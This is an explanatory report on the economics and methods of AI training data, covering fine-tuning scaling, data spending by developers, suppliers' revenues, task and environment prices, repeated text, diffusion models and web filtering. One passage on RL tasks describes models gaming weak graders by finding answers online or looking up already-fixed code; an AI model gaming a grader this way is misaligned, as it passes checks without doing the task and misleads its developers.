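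Fu and Zhan fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an older family of language models, on seven amounts of data, from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs. They trained each of the 35 models until its loss on test data stopped falling and began to rise, and recorded the lowest point. That minimum fitted a product better than a sum:

lowest loss ≈ 100 × N^−0.16 × U^−0.21

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and U is the number of unique pairs. The compute needed to reach the minimum loss grew roughly as N^0.49 × U^0.92. It grew more slowly than model size because larger models needed fewer training steps. Dividing each loss exponent by the matching compute exponent shows how loss falls with compute, with an exponent of 0.16/0.49 ≈ 0.33 for a larger model and 0.21/0.92 ≈ 0.22 for more pairs. Before rounding, the exponent for a larger model is 1.46 times the other. Ten times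 as much fine-tuning compute would therefore cut the loss by about 53% if used for a larger model and 40% if used for more pairs.

A direct comparison supports this. A model with 86 million parameters and about 20,000 pairs reached a loss of 0.690, while one with 26 million parameters and about 40,000 pairs reached 0.720. The larger model used 8% more compute, but giving the smaller one the same amount wouldn't have helped, because it had already reached its minimum loss.

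Because the formula multiplies its terms, it gives no optimal balance between data and compute. It always favours a larger model, so the only limits are which models are available and what the developer can afford to serve. This pattern can't hold indefinitely, and the largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards.

Fu and Zhan also count only the compute for fine-tuning. They leave out the cost of the pairs, which people often have to label, and the cost of pretraining the larger model. Including labeling costs would strengthen the case for the larger model, which used half as many pairs, but including pretraining costs would weaken it unless the developer can download a pretrained model.

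## How much do AI developers spend on data?

AI developers now spend heavily on data that they commission people to make. Few developers publish what they spend, so most totals come from leaked documents or outsiders' estimates.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and practice tasks for its models, and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog, a technology news site. Leaked projections in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* put training costs at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. The planned data spending was roughly a ninth of projected training costs in 2025. If the data budget grows at a steady rate to $8 billion in 2030, it will be about $1.5 billion in 2026, or 8% of that year's projected training costs.

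With the same steady growth, spending on data would total about $21 billion from 2026 to 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors it plans to spend about $600 billion by 2030 on computing infrastructure, which will serve users as well as train models. The data spending would be equal to 3–4% of that amount.

By contrast, another leaked projection, reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, shows spending on data falling from $500 million a year to $200 million by the end of the decade. That projection may be older, or it may cover only purchases of existing data, not experts' pay.

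Anthropic's compute figure comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an official filing that US law requires before a public sale of shares. The company filed it on 26 October. Citing the filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Compute and infrastructure expense therefore equalled 55% of revenue.

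The usual figure for Anthropic's data spending is much less well supported. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, gives an estimate in the tens of millions of dollars a year, but it covers only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, which may explain part of the gap.

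| Developer and period | Data | Compute | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion (leaked plan) | Over $9 billion, training only (leaked) | About 11% |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030 | $21 billion (interpolated from leaked plans) | $600 billion, all uses (reported plan) | 3–4% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.5 billion, if it spent the reported $1 billion evenly | $8.9 billion, with infrastructure (disclosed) | About 6% |

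Epoch AI finds that the final training runs of released models account for a minority of developers' research and development compute. Data would therefore look far more expensive compared with one final run, the comparison Kandpal and Raffel made, than with all research and development compute.

Lack of cash doesn't explain why Anthropic's share is small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at about $800 billion, though *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure for compute. A billion dollars of data is tiny next to either compute figure.

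### What the suppliers earn

Suppliers' revenues offer a partial check, since they include spending by many developers. The following estimates come from Latka, a site that collects company revenues, and aren't all for the same year.

| Supplier | Estimated annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion |
| micro1 | $1 billion |
| Scale AI | $870 million |
| Invisible | $410 million |
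| Snorkel AI | $375 million |
| Turing | $300 million |
| Prolific | $72 million |

The total is about $6.2 billion. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue estimates spending across all suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' internal efforts. The two figures are fairly close, though they may be partly based on the same rumours. Even $7 billion is less than 40% of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on training in 2026.

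Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, is the best documented of these companies. Its entry is an annualised revenue rate, which its chief executive says had doubled from $1 billion in four months, in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose models.

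*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months. If 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, as the company has claimed, they earn an average of about $525 a week, or about twelve hours' pay at $45 an hour. Most of them must therefore work part-time or irregularly.

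### What the money buys

ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a content writer who lost her work to AI and joined a Mercor project after seeing an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single item took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and Mercor later cancelled it.

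AI developers need rubrics because a computer can't automatically check most professional work, such as a financial analysis, the way it can check whether a program runs. A specialist lists what a good analysis must contain, and a language model marks each attempt against the list.

Specialists earn more than Katya did. ForkLog reports that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn over $120, citing the company's figures. Suppose an item takes an expert four hours at $90 an hour. The expert receives $360, and if that is two-thirds of the price, the developer pays $540. If the question, answer and rubric total 1,000 words, the text costs $432,000 per million tokens, over 4,000 times as much as text from scanned second-hand books.

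The other main purchase is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with the tools to edit it. A task adds an instruction, such as fixing a bug, and a grader that scores the result, for instance by running the program's tests. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are training models to use office software such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Cerner's health-records apps.

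| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost only $6 million. Each copy can also support hundreds of tasks. A copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, so the tasks and graders are usually the larger expense.

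Prices in China look similar. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150–440) for one record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work.

### Why a few thousand tasks can be worth more than a library

For $5 million, a developer could buy 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, or buy and scan books containing 50 billion tokens. If the developer already has 10 trillion tokens, the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper imply that adding the books would lower the loss by about 0.00013. The books might still add rare facts, but the average gain is negligible.

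With the tasks, by contrast, the model produces its own training material. It attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. At 64 attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, 5,000 tasks yield 32 billion tokens of scored work in one run. All of it concerns things the developer wants the model to do, and much of it shows steps people rarely write down, such as recovering from a wrong click. Developers can also reuse successful attempts as ordinary training text.

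The volume of those tokens overstates how much information they contain, since a long attempt may receive only one score. Direct comparisons between tasks and text of equal cost are hard to find. The capability gap between GPT-4o and o3, described earlier, shows that reinforcement learning can add a lot, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tasks rather than extra compute.

A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so if all of them pass or all fail, the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, and most of the compute used on the task is wasted.

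One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A developer can train every new model on the same scanned book, but a purchased task can become too easy as models improve, so some of the annual spending goes to replacing such tasks.

Training with a bad grader can also reinforce cheating. A model may find the answer online, or look up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug, and the grader may accept this. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, after a check of 138 of them found substantial faults in 59.4%. Part of the price of a good task covers repeated attempts to find such faults.

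### How tasks compete with compute, and why they also need it

A developer pays for an environment once but uses compute every time a model practises in it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost for long tasks. They assume 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts, and $15 per million tokens, which was the public price of xAI's Grok 4:

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per run

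If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that spending only $100 on the task itself would make little sense, because a poor task would waste the much larger sum spent on compute. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument.

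The $2,400 figure is probably too high. A public price includes the seller's margin, and a developer couldn't necessarily sell all of that capacity to customers. If producing the tokens costs a tenth of the price, the lifetime compute costs $240. However, Epoch AI assumes that chips do only 5–20% of their theoretical maximum work in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining, which makes each useful operation more expensive.

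How much to spend on each task also depends on how far money improves it. Suppose that spending 1% more on a task makes it ε% more useful, and that its lifetime compute costs c. For a fixed total budget, the best price per task is

k = c × ε / (1 − ε)

Tasks then account for a share ε of the combined spending on tasks and the compute they use. If c is $2,400, the best price is $2,400 when ε is 0.5, $600 when it is 0.2, and about $270 when it is 0.1. This simple model ignores the declining value of additional tasks. Because tasks and compute are complements, expensive compute justifies better tasks, but it justifies spending equal sums on both only if ε is about a half. OpenAI's split in 2025 would fit an ε of about 0.1, although its training bill also covered pretraining, which doesn't use these tasks.

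Within a fixed budget, spending more on tasks leaves less for chips, but a larger stock of tasks also gives the developer more reason to buy chips. A developer could buy a million tasks at $1,000 each for $1 billion, and training on them would take another $2.4 billion of compute on Erdil and colleagues' figures. Scanned books, by contrast, cost far more to obtain than to train on.

### The case for spending far more

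In his July 2026 proposal, Depue expects developers to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, and argues that governments and companies should plan data collection on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. To reach $100 billion, spending would have to almost double every year from its current $7 billion. His forecast is more than twelve times what OpenAI plans to spend on data in 2030.

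He argues that the web lacks much of what people know about their jobs, because that knowledge is in private files or was never recorded. Better methods of learning from existing text can't recover facts that nobody recorded. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, or at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at software engineering if developers had equally complete data for those fields.

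He also expects extra data to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that takes a system from 98% to 99% of a job still leaves some of the work to a person, but one that takes it to 100% may let a company automate the job, and so could justify a much higher price. This is a good reason to doubt that diminishing returns in average loss mean diminishing returns in economic value, though it applies only where the last few cases prevent automation.

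Depue suggests taking a census of existing data, then forecasting what models will still do badly in 2030. Developers could then license the missing data, buy whole companies for their records, or run businesses at a loss to observe the work. He also suggests that developers persuade important companies to stop deleting records now, before anyone has agreed to buy the records.

The size of Depue's forecast is harder to defend. He reasons that developers should invest equally in data and compute because the two are equally important, but needing two inputs in proportion doesn't mean spending the same amount on each, as the calculations for pretraining showed. Another difficulty, raised in a reader's reply to Depue, is that companies with valuable records have good reason not to sell them to a developer that could offer the same expertise to their competitors. The reader would prefer models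 that learn on the job inside each company, without passing what they learn back to the developer.

### Why budgets may stay small

If software can generate tasks, developers won't need to pay a person for each one. A program can already produce endless arithmetic problems with known answers, and a language model can build a copy of a website much faster than a programmer can. Erdil and colleagues object that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker training signals. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the AI-built copies are too buggy to use. These objections will weaken if models get better at building and checking tasks.

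Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. This suggests that it has automated much of its own staff's work, but most of its revenue still goes to contractors. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030, which would cut its direct costs from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of sales. Some of the increase may come from selling different services.

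Developers can also get data without paying a supplier. They can build environments themselves, use records from their own products, or work with the companies whose software they want models to operate. Barber and Denain heard that developers were doing more of this work in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their plans secret. Suppliers' revenue could therefore fall even as developers put more effort into data.

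Buyers are becoming more demanding too. Huang and Wang describe Chinese developers that train models with and without a purchased dataset, calculate the return, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be messy. The Information argues that data startups have little lasting protection against competitors, and notes that Anthropic has tried many of them. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company will use its new funding to sell evaluations of AI agents to other businesses.

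Spending on data suppliers has grown quickly so far, and the revenue of one supplier, Mercor, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's projection that its data spending will shrink. But compute budgets are also growing quickly. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training in 2024, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, and expected to spend six times as much in 2026. Data budgets can therefore keep rising for years while shrinking relative to compute budgets.

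## How many times can the same text be used?

A developer that doesn't want to pay for more text can train again on the text it already has. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an extra pass costs about $1.15 per million tokens, while a million new tokens from scanned books cost around $100. Repetition is therefore the cheapest substitute for new text, as long as the model still learns something from each extra pass.

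### A formula for effective data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit of repeating text fades in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text, including repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained once on 178 billion. Models that made up to four passes also did about as well on practical tests as those trained on fresh text.

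Their formula assumes that each pass is worth slightly less than the one before. If a developer has U unique tokens and makes R passes after the first, the effective data is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* determines how fast repetition loses its value. The experiments gave an R* of about 15, which makes each pass worth roughly 6% less than the previous one. D′ then replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula. For four passes, R is 3, so every unique token counts as

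1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 fresh tokens

Training on the same text 16 times is equivalent to training once on about 10.5 times as much new text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The 4 trillion distinct English tokens that Penedo and colleagues found in web crawls would therefore be worth about 15 trillion new tokens after four passes, and at most 64 trillion after any number of passes.

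Combined with the prices calculated earlier, the formula also gives the cheapest number of passes for each kind of text. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the table shows the total cost of the text and all the training passes, divided by the effective data.

| Passes | Effective passes | Web text: cost per million effective tokens | Scanned books: cost per million effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
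| 1 | 1 | $1.71 | $101 |
| 4 | 3.7 | $1.39 | $28 |
| 16 | 10.5 | $1.81 | $11 |
| 33 | 14.2 | $2.71 | $9.70 |
| 100 | 16 | $7.23 | $13 |

Filtered web text is so cheap that its cost per effective token is lowest at about four passes, compared with about 33 for books. But the formula behind these figures assumes that extra passes never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, including runs of 44 passes, and acknowledged that their formula doesn't cover this. The figure of 33 passes for books is therefore well within the range where the formula is unreliable.

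### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation methods discourage a model from memorising repeated text. The usual one for language models is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, so a learned pattern fades unless the text keeps reinforcing it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data increased the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the team tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, larger models consistently did better. The two largest did best with eight passes and a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the standard value.

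The team improved on this with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they see the text. Each model did best with more passes and less weight decay than a model used alone, probably because the models overfit in different ways and averaging cancels some of their errors.

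Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency, which is how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Data efficiency of the best trained model or ensemble | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The first column is safer to rely on, because the 5.17 comes from extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, using curves fitted to a few points each.

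An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, training one model to imitate others. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of its size. A developer could therefore use the ensemble only during training and serve the smaller model.

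The paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematics, but repeating the text contributed little to it. The team continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same dataset. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, repetition raised it to 35.8%, and ensembling raised it to 40.6%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, without the smaller batches, so the comparison overstates the gain from repetition and ensembling.

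These methods also become expensive as the amount of text grows. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters each for 16 passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs $360 at October's rental prices. With 200 billion tokens and the same ratio of parameters to text, the models would be a thousand times larger, and training them would take a million times as much compute and cost about $360 million.

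### A larger model or more passes?

When unique text is limited, a developer can use extra compute to make more passes over it or to train a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues advised doing both, but increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the model's size. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained for more passes reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla rule, despite being 27% smaller.

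Lovelace and colleagues gave the opposite advice in May 2026, after training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, with T as the total number of training tokens, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P × R × N/U

Every repeated token counts in full towards T, but the last term grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text. The fitted value of P was 0.023. For a model with 1 billion parameters, four passes over 20 billion tokens add 0.0035 to the loss, while four passes over 200 million add 0.35. In a more detailed version, which fitted better, doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty.

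Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that three formulas predicted would be best, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
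| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

With half as much compute, the three formulas had given perplexities of 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48. Doubling the compute therefore made the models chosen with the two older formulas worse, because they had more parameters and were also trained for more passes. With the new formula, the number of passes fell from five to three and the compute went into a much larger model.

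The two sets of advice conflict partly because of how Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their formula. They took the basic Chinchilla constants from DeepMind's runs, although their own models used different software and split text into tokens differently. Lovelace and colleagues found that those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 runs that made a single pass, where repetition can't be a factor. The formula also had a term that discounted parameters beyond what the unique text could support. Once fitted to the data, this term partly corrected for the wrong constants, which made large models look less useful than they were. When Lovelace and colleagues estimated the constants from the 2023 runs themselves, the basic formula explained 99% of the variation, the discount on large models almost disappeared, and the advice reversed.

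This doesn't explain why the smaller model did better in the 2023 test, which used at least 300 times as much compute as any of the tests by Lovelace and colleagues. The 2023 test was only one pair of runs, but it leaves some doubt about whether the newer advice holds at larger scales.

The case for fewer passes also depends on regularisation, and it weakens when regularisation is better. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty constant P fell by about 70%. Stronger weight decay made models worse if they saw each token only once, so it helps only when repetition is heavy enough. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model under standard weight decay had 5 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 18.16 after two passes. Under strong weight decay, the best model was half that size and reached 16.63 after four passes.

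*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) resolves another apparent conflict, over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. They do, but only if the dataset doesn't grow with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to about 4 for 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

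In their main experiments, tokens in a second pass were worth 87–102% as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after approximately

2.7 × (T/N)^0.24 passes

That is about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter and ten at 300. In about a quarter of the cases that could be checked, heavy repetition left a model worse than one that had seen the same text only once. These models were trained without weight decay, so a well-regularised model should tolerate more repetition.

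The exact split of compute between parameters and passes over the text may matter less than has been argued. Chai and Xiong found that choosing the model size as if repeated tokens were fresh barely changed the loss, up to the point where extra compute stopped helping. The large differences in the test by Lovelace and colleagues came from models with roughly 0.7 to 7 training tokens per parameter, well below the usual ratios.

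### What to repeat, and in what order

The order in which text is repeated can also affect how much a model learns from it. Chai and Xiong trained some models on the whole dataset before repeating any of it, and others on each portion several times in a row before moving to the next. The second method increased the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is well over 1 bit per token. Shuffling the portions between passes made almost no difference.

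How many times a text can be reused also depends on what kind of text it is. Chai and Xiong trained a separate small model on each of seven sources, and all seven models improved for at least four passes. By the sixteenth pass, the model trained on code had become much worse than at its best point, while the model trained on books had not. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model may have less left to learn from it after the first few passes. If this holds for larger models, it would help developers that buy books, because they most want to reuse text that was expensive.

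A developer with a small specialised collection usually mixes it with general text. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested mixes in which a collection of 100 million tokens made up 80% of the training text. For a model with 520 million parameters, the best number of passes they tried was 8 for medical papers and 12 for court opinions. The number that worked best for an 80-million-parameter model would have increased the larger model's loss by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text. On mathematical text, 8 passes worked better than 16 in all 12 paired runs and used half the compute.

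A developer can't safely choose the number of passes from one small experiment. Wang and Kanamori instead measured how the results changed across three small model sizes and used the trend to pick three candidate numbers of passes for the larger model. For both the medical and the legal text, the candidates included the best of the seven numbers they had originally tried.

### Do diffusion models tolerate more repetition?

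A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. It writes by starting with a fully hidden passage and filling it in over several steps. Each training pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. They estimated an R* of about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for autoregressive ones. With an R* of 500, 100 passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 91 times as much unique text. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model made 500 passes and reached a lower final loss than the best autoregressive model, which made 50.

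*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with more text. The team trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests. In smaller experiments, a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens roughly matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

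This tolerance for repetition has limits, and exploiting it takes a lot of compute. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 21,345 training runs, found that diffusion models also overfit eventually. It estimates that one with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. That would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model 40 times as large. When there is enough text to train in a single pass, ordinary models learn more from the same compute.

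It is also doubtful that diffusion itself explains the advantage. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six tests and a diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with random tokens hidden from its input scored 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for almost all the difference. Other kinds of regularisation raised the ordinary model's score further, to 50.0% with stronger weight decay and 51.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal signals during training.

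Xu, Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026). They compared the two kinds of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million unique tokens.

| Model | Loss with standard weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The last column suggests that most of the earlier gap came from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary ones. It doesn't prove that the ordinary model was better, because the diffusion losses are upper bounds. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but didn't close the gap, but the later results show that the strength and type of regularisation matter.

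Xu and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of hidden tokens without switching to diffusion. They trained ordinary models to predict the next token on each passage twice, once with the passage intact and once with random tokens hidden. This improved every model size they tested, even with strong weight decay, and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it roughly doubled the compute for each training step. The largest gain on a practical test was about ten percentage points, on yes-or-no questions, but this is less impressive because the original model had scored 45%, below random guessing.

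The same experiments showed that the best possible loss depends on model size and unique text together. Xu and colleagues found that going from 100 to 400 million unique tokens helped large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts an equal gain for all. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The first term in the brackets dominates when the model is small, so extra text barely matters, but the second dominates when the model is large, and text becomes the main limit. On runs left out of the fit, the new formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

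### From small experiments to frontier models

All of these experiments are small by current standards. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion in their main experiments, while Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion. The largest run described here, the 150 passes over Python code, used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used about 2,400 times as much.

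Formulas that fit small experiments well can be badly wrong when extrapolated to much larger scales. For a very large model with a trillion unique tokens, the formula of Xu and colleagues predicts a loss of about 1.25, far below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated as the lowest loss possible with any amount of text. The two studies used different data, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Kim and colleagues also expect their gains in data efficiency to persist with more text, but they base this on only four dataset sizes.

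Muennighoff and colleagues cite some evidence from a larger model. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, improved throughout 4.25 passes over its training text. Nobody trained a matching model on fresh text, however, so it is unknown how much the repetition hurt performance.

The ratio of parameters to unique tokens is probably a better guide to the harm from repetition than the number of passes alone. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on eight passes over a trillion unique tokens would raise its loss by only about 0.003 compared with training on 8 trillion fresh tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, the difference would be about 0.5. Both figures are long extrapolations from models trained without weight decay, and strong regularisation should reduce the second considerably. Even so, they suggest that repeated text can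 make up much of the training data for small, overtrained models, while developers of the largest models will still need new text.

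## When is it worth throwing text away?

A developer who has to repeat text can choose which text to repeat. Filtering out text that seems to be of little use raises the average value of a token but leaves fewer tokens, so a long training run has to repeat them several times. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered English dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Llama 3's, at 15 trillion tokens, would take about four passes over it. The unfiltered text behind it has 240 trillion tokens, enough for sixteen such runs without repetition.

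### How a modern filter works

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, made DCLM-Baseline from the 200 billion documents that Common Crawl had collected before 2023. They processed the pages in four steps:

1. Software extracts the main text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but models trained on those averaged 20.7 on a set of 22 tests, against 24.1 with a better extractor. (On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.)
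2. Fixed rules remove pages that aren't in English, repeat themselves too much or lack ordinary words such as "the" and "with".
3. A deduplication program keeps a compact record of the text it has already seen and removes documents and paragraphs that mostly repeat it.
4. A small classifier scores each remaining page by its words and word pairs, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

The classifier's training examples matter more than its sophistication. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half, which served as examples of good text, were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Filtering with this classifier gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. In smaller tests, the simple classifier also beat using a language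 model to classify pages as useful or not. Keeping 20% of the pages instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much each filter keeps of a random sample from the same 240 trillion tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Limits on repetition only | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
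| All the fixed rules together | 13% |
| Rules, deduplication and classifier | 2.1% |

Much of what the English filter removes is presumably good text in other languages, so these shares overstate how much of the web is rubbish.

On the full collection, the process kept 1.6% of the tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, then scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Filtering doesn't account for all of this result, because Li and colleagues also added maths and code datasets. When they took a third of the training mix from traditional sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts), a model trained on loosely filtered web text improved, but the score with DCLM-Baseline fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

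To find filtering rules for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse selection from the same 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics. They settled on three rules. One drops pages on which at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation, and the others target duplicated lines and very short lines. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

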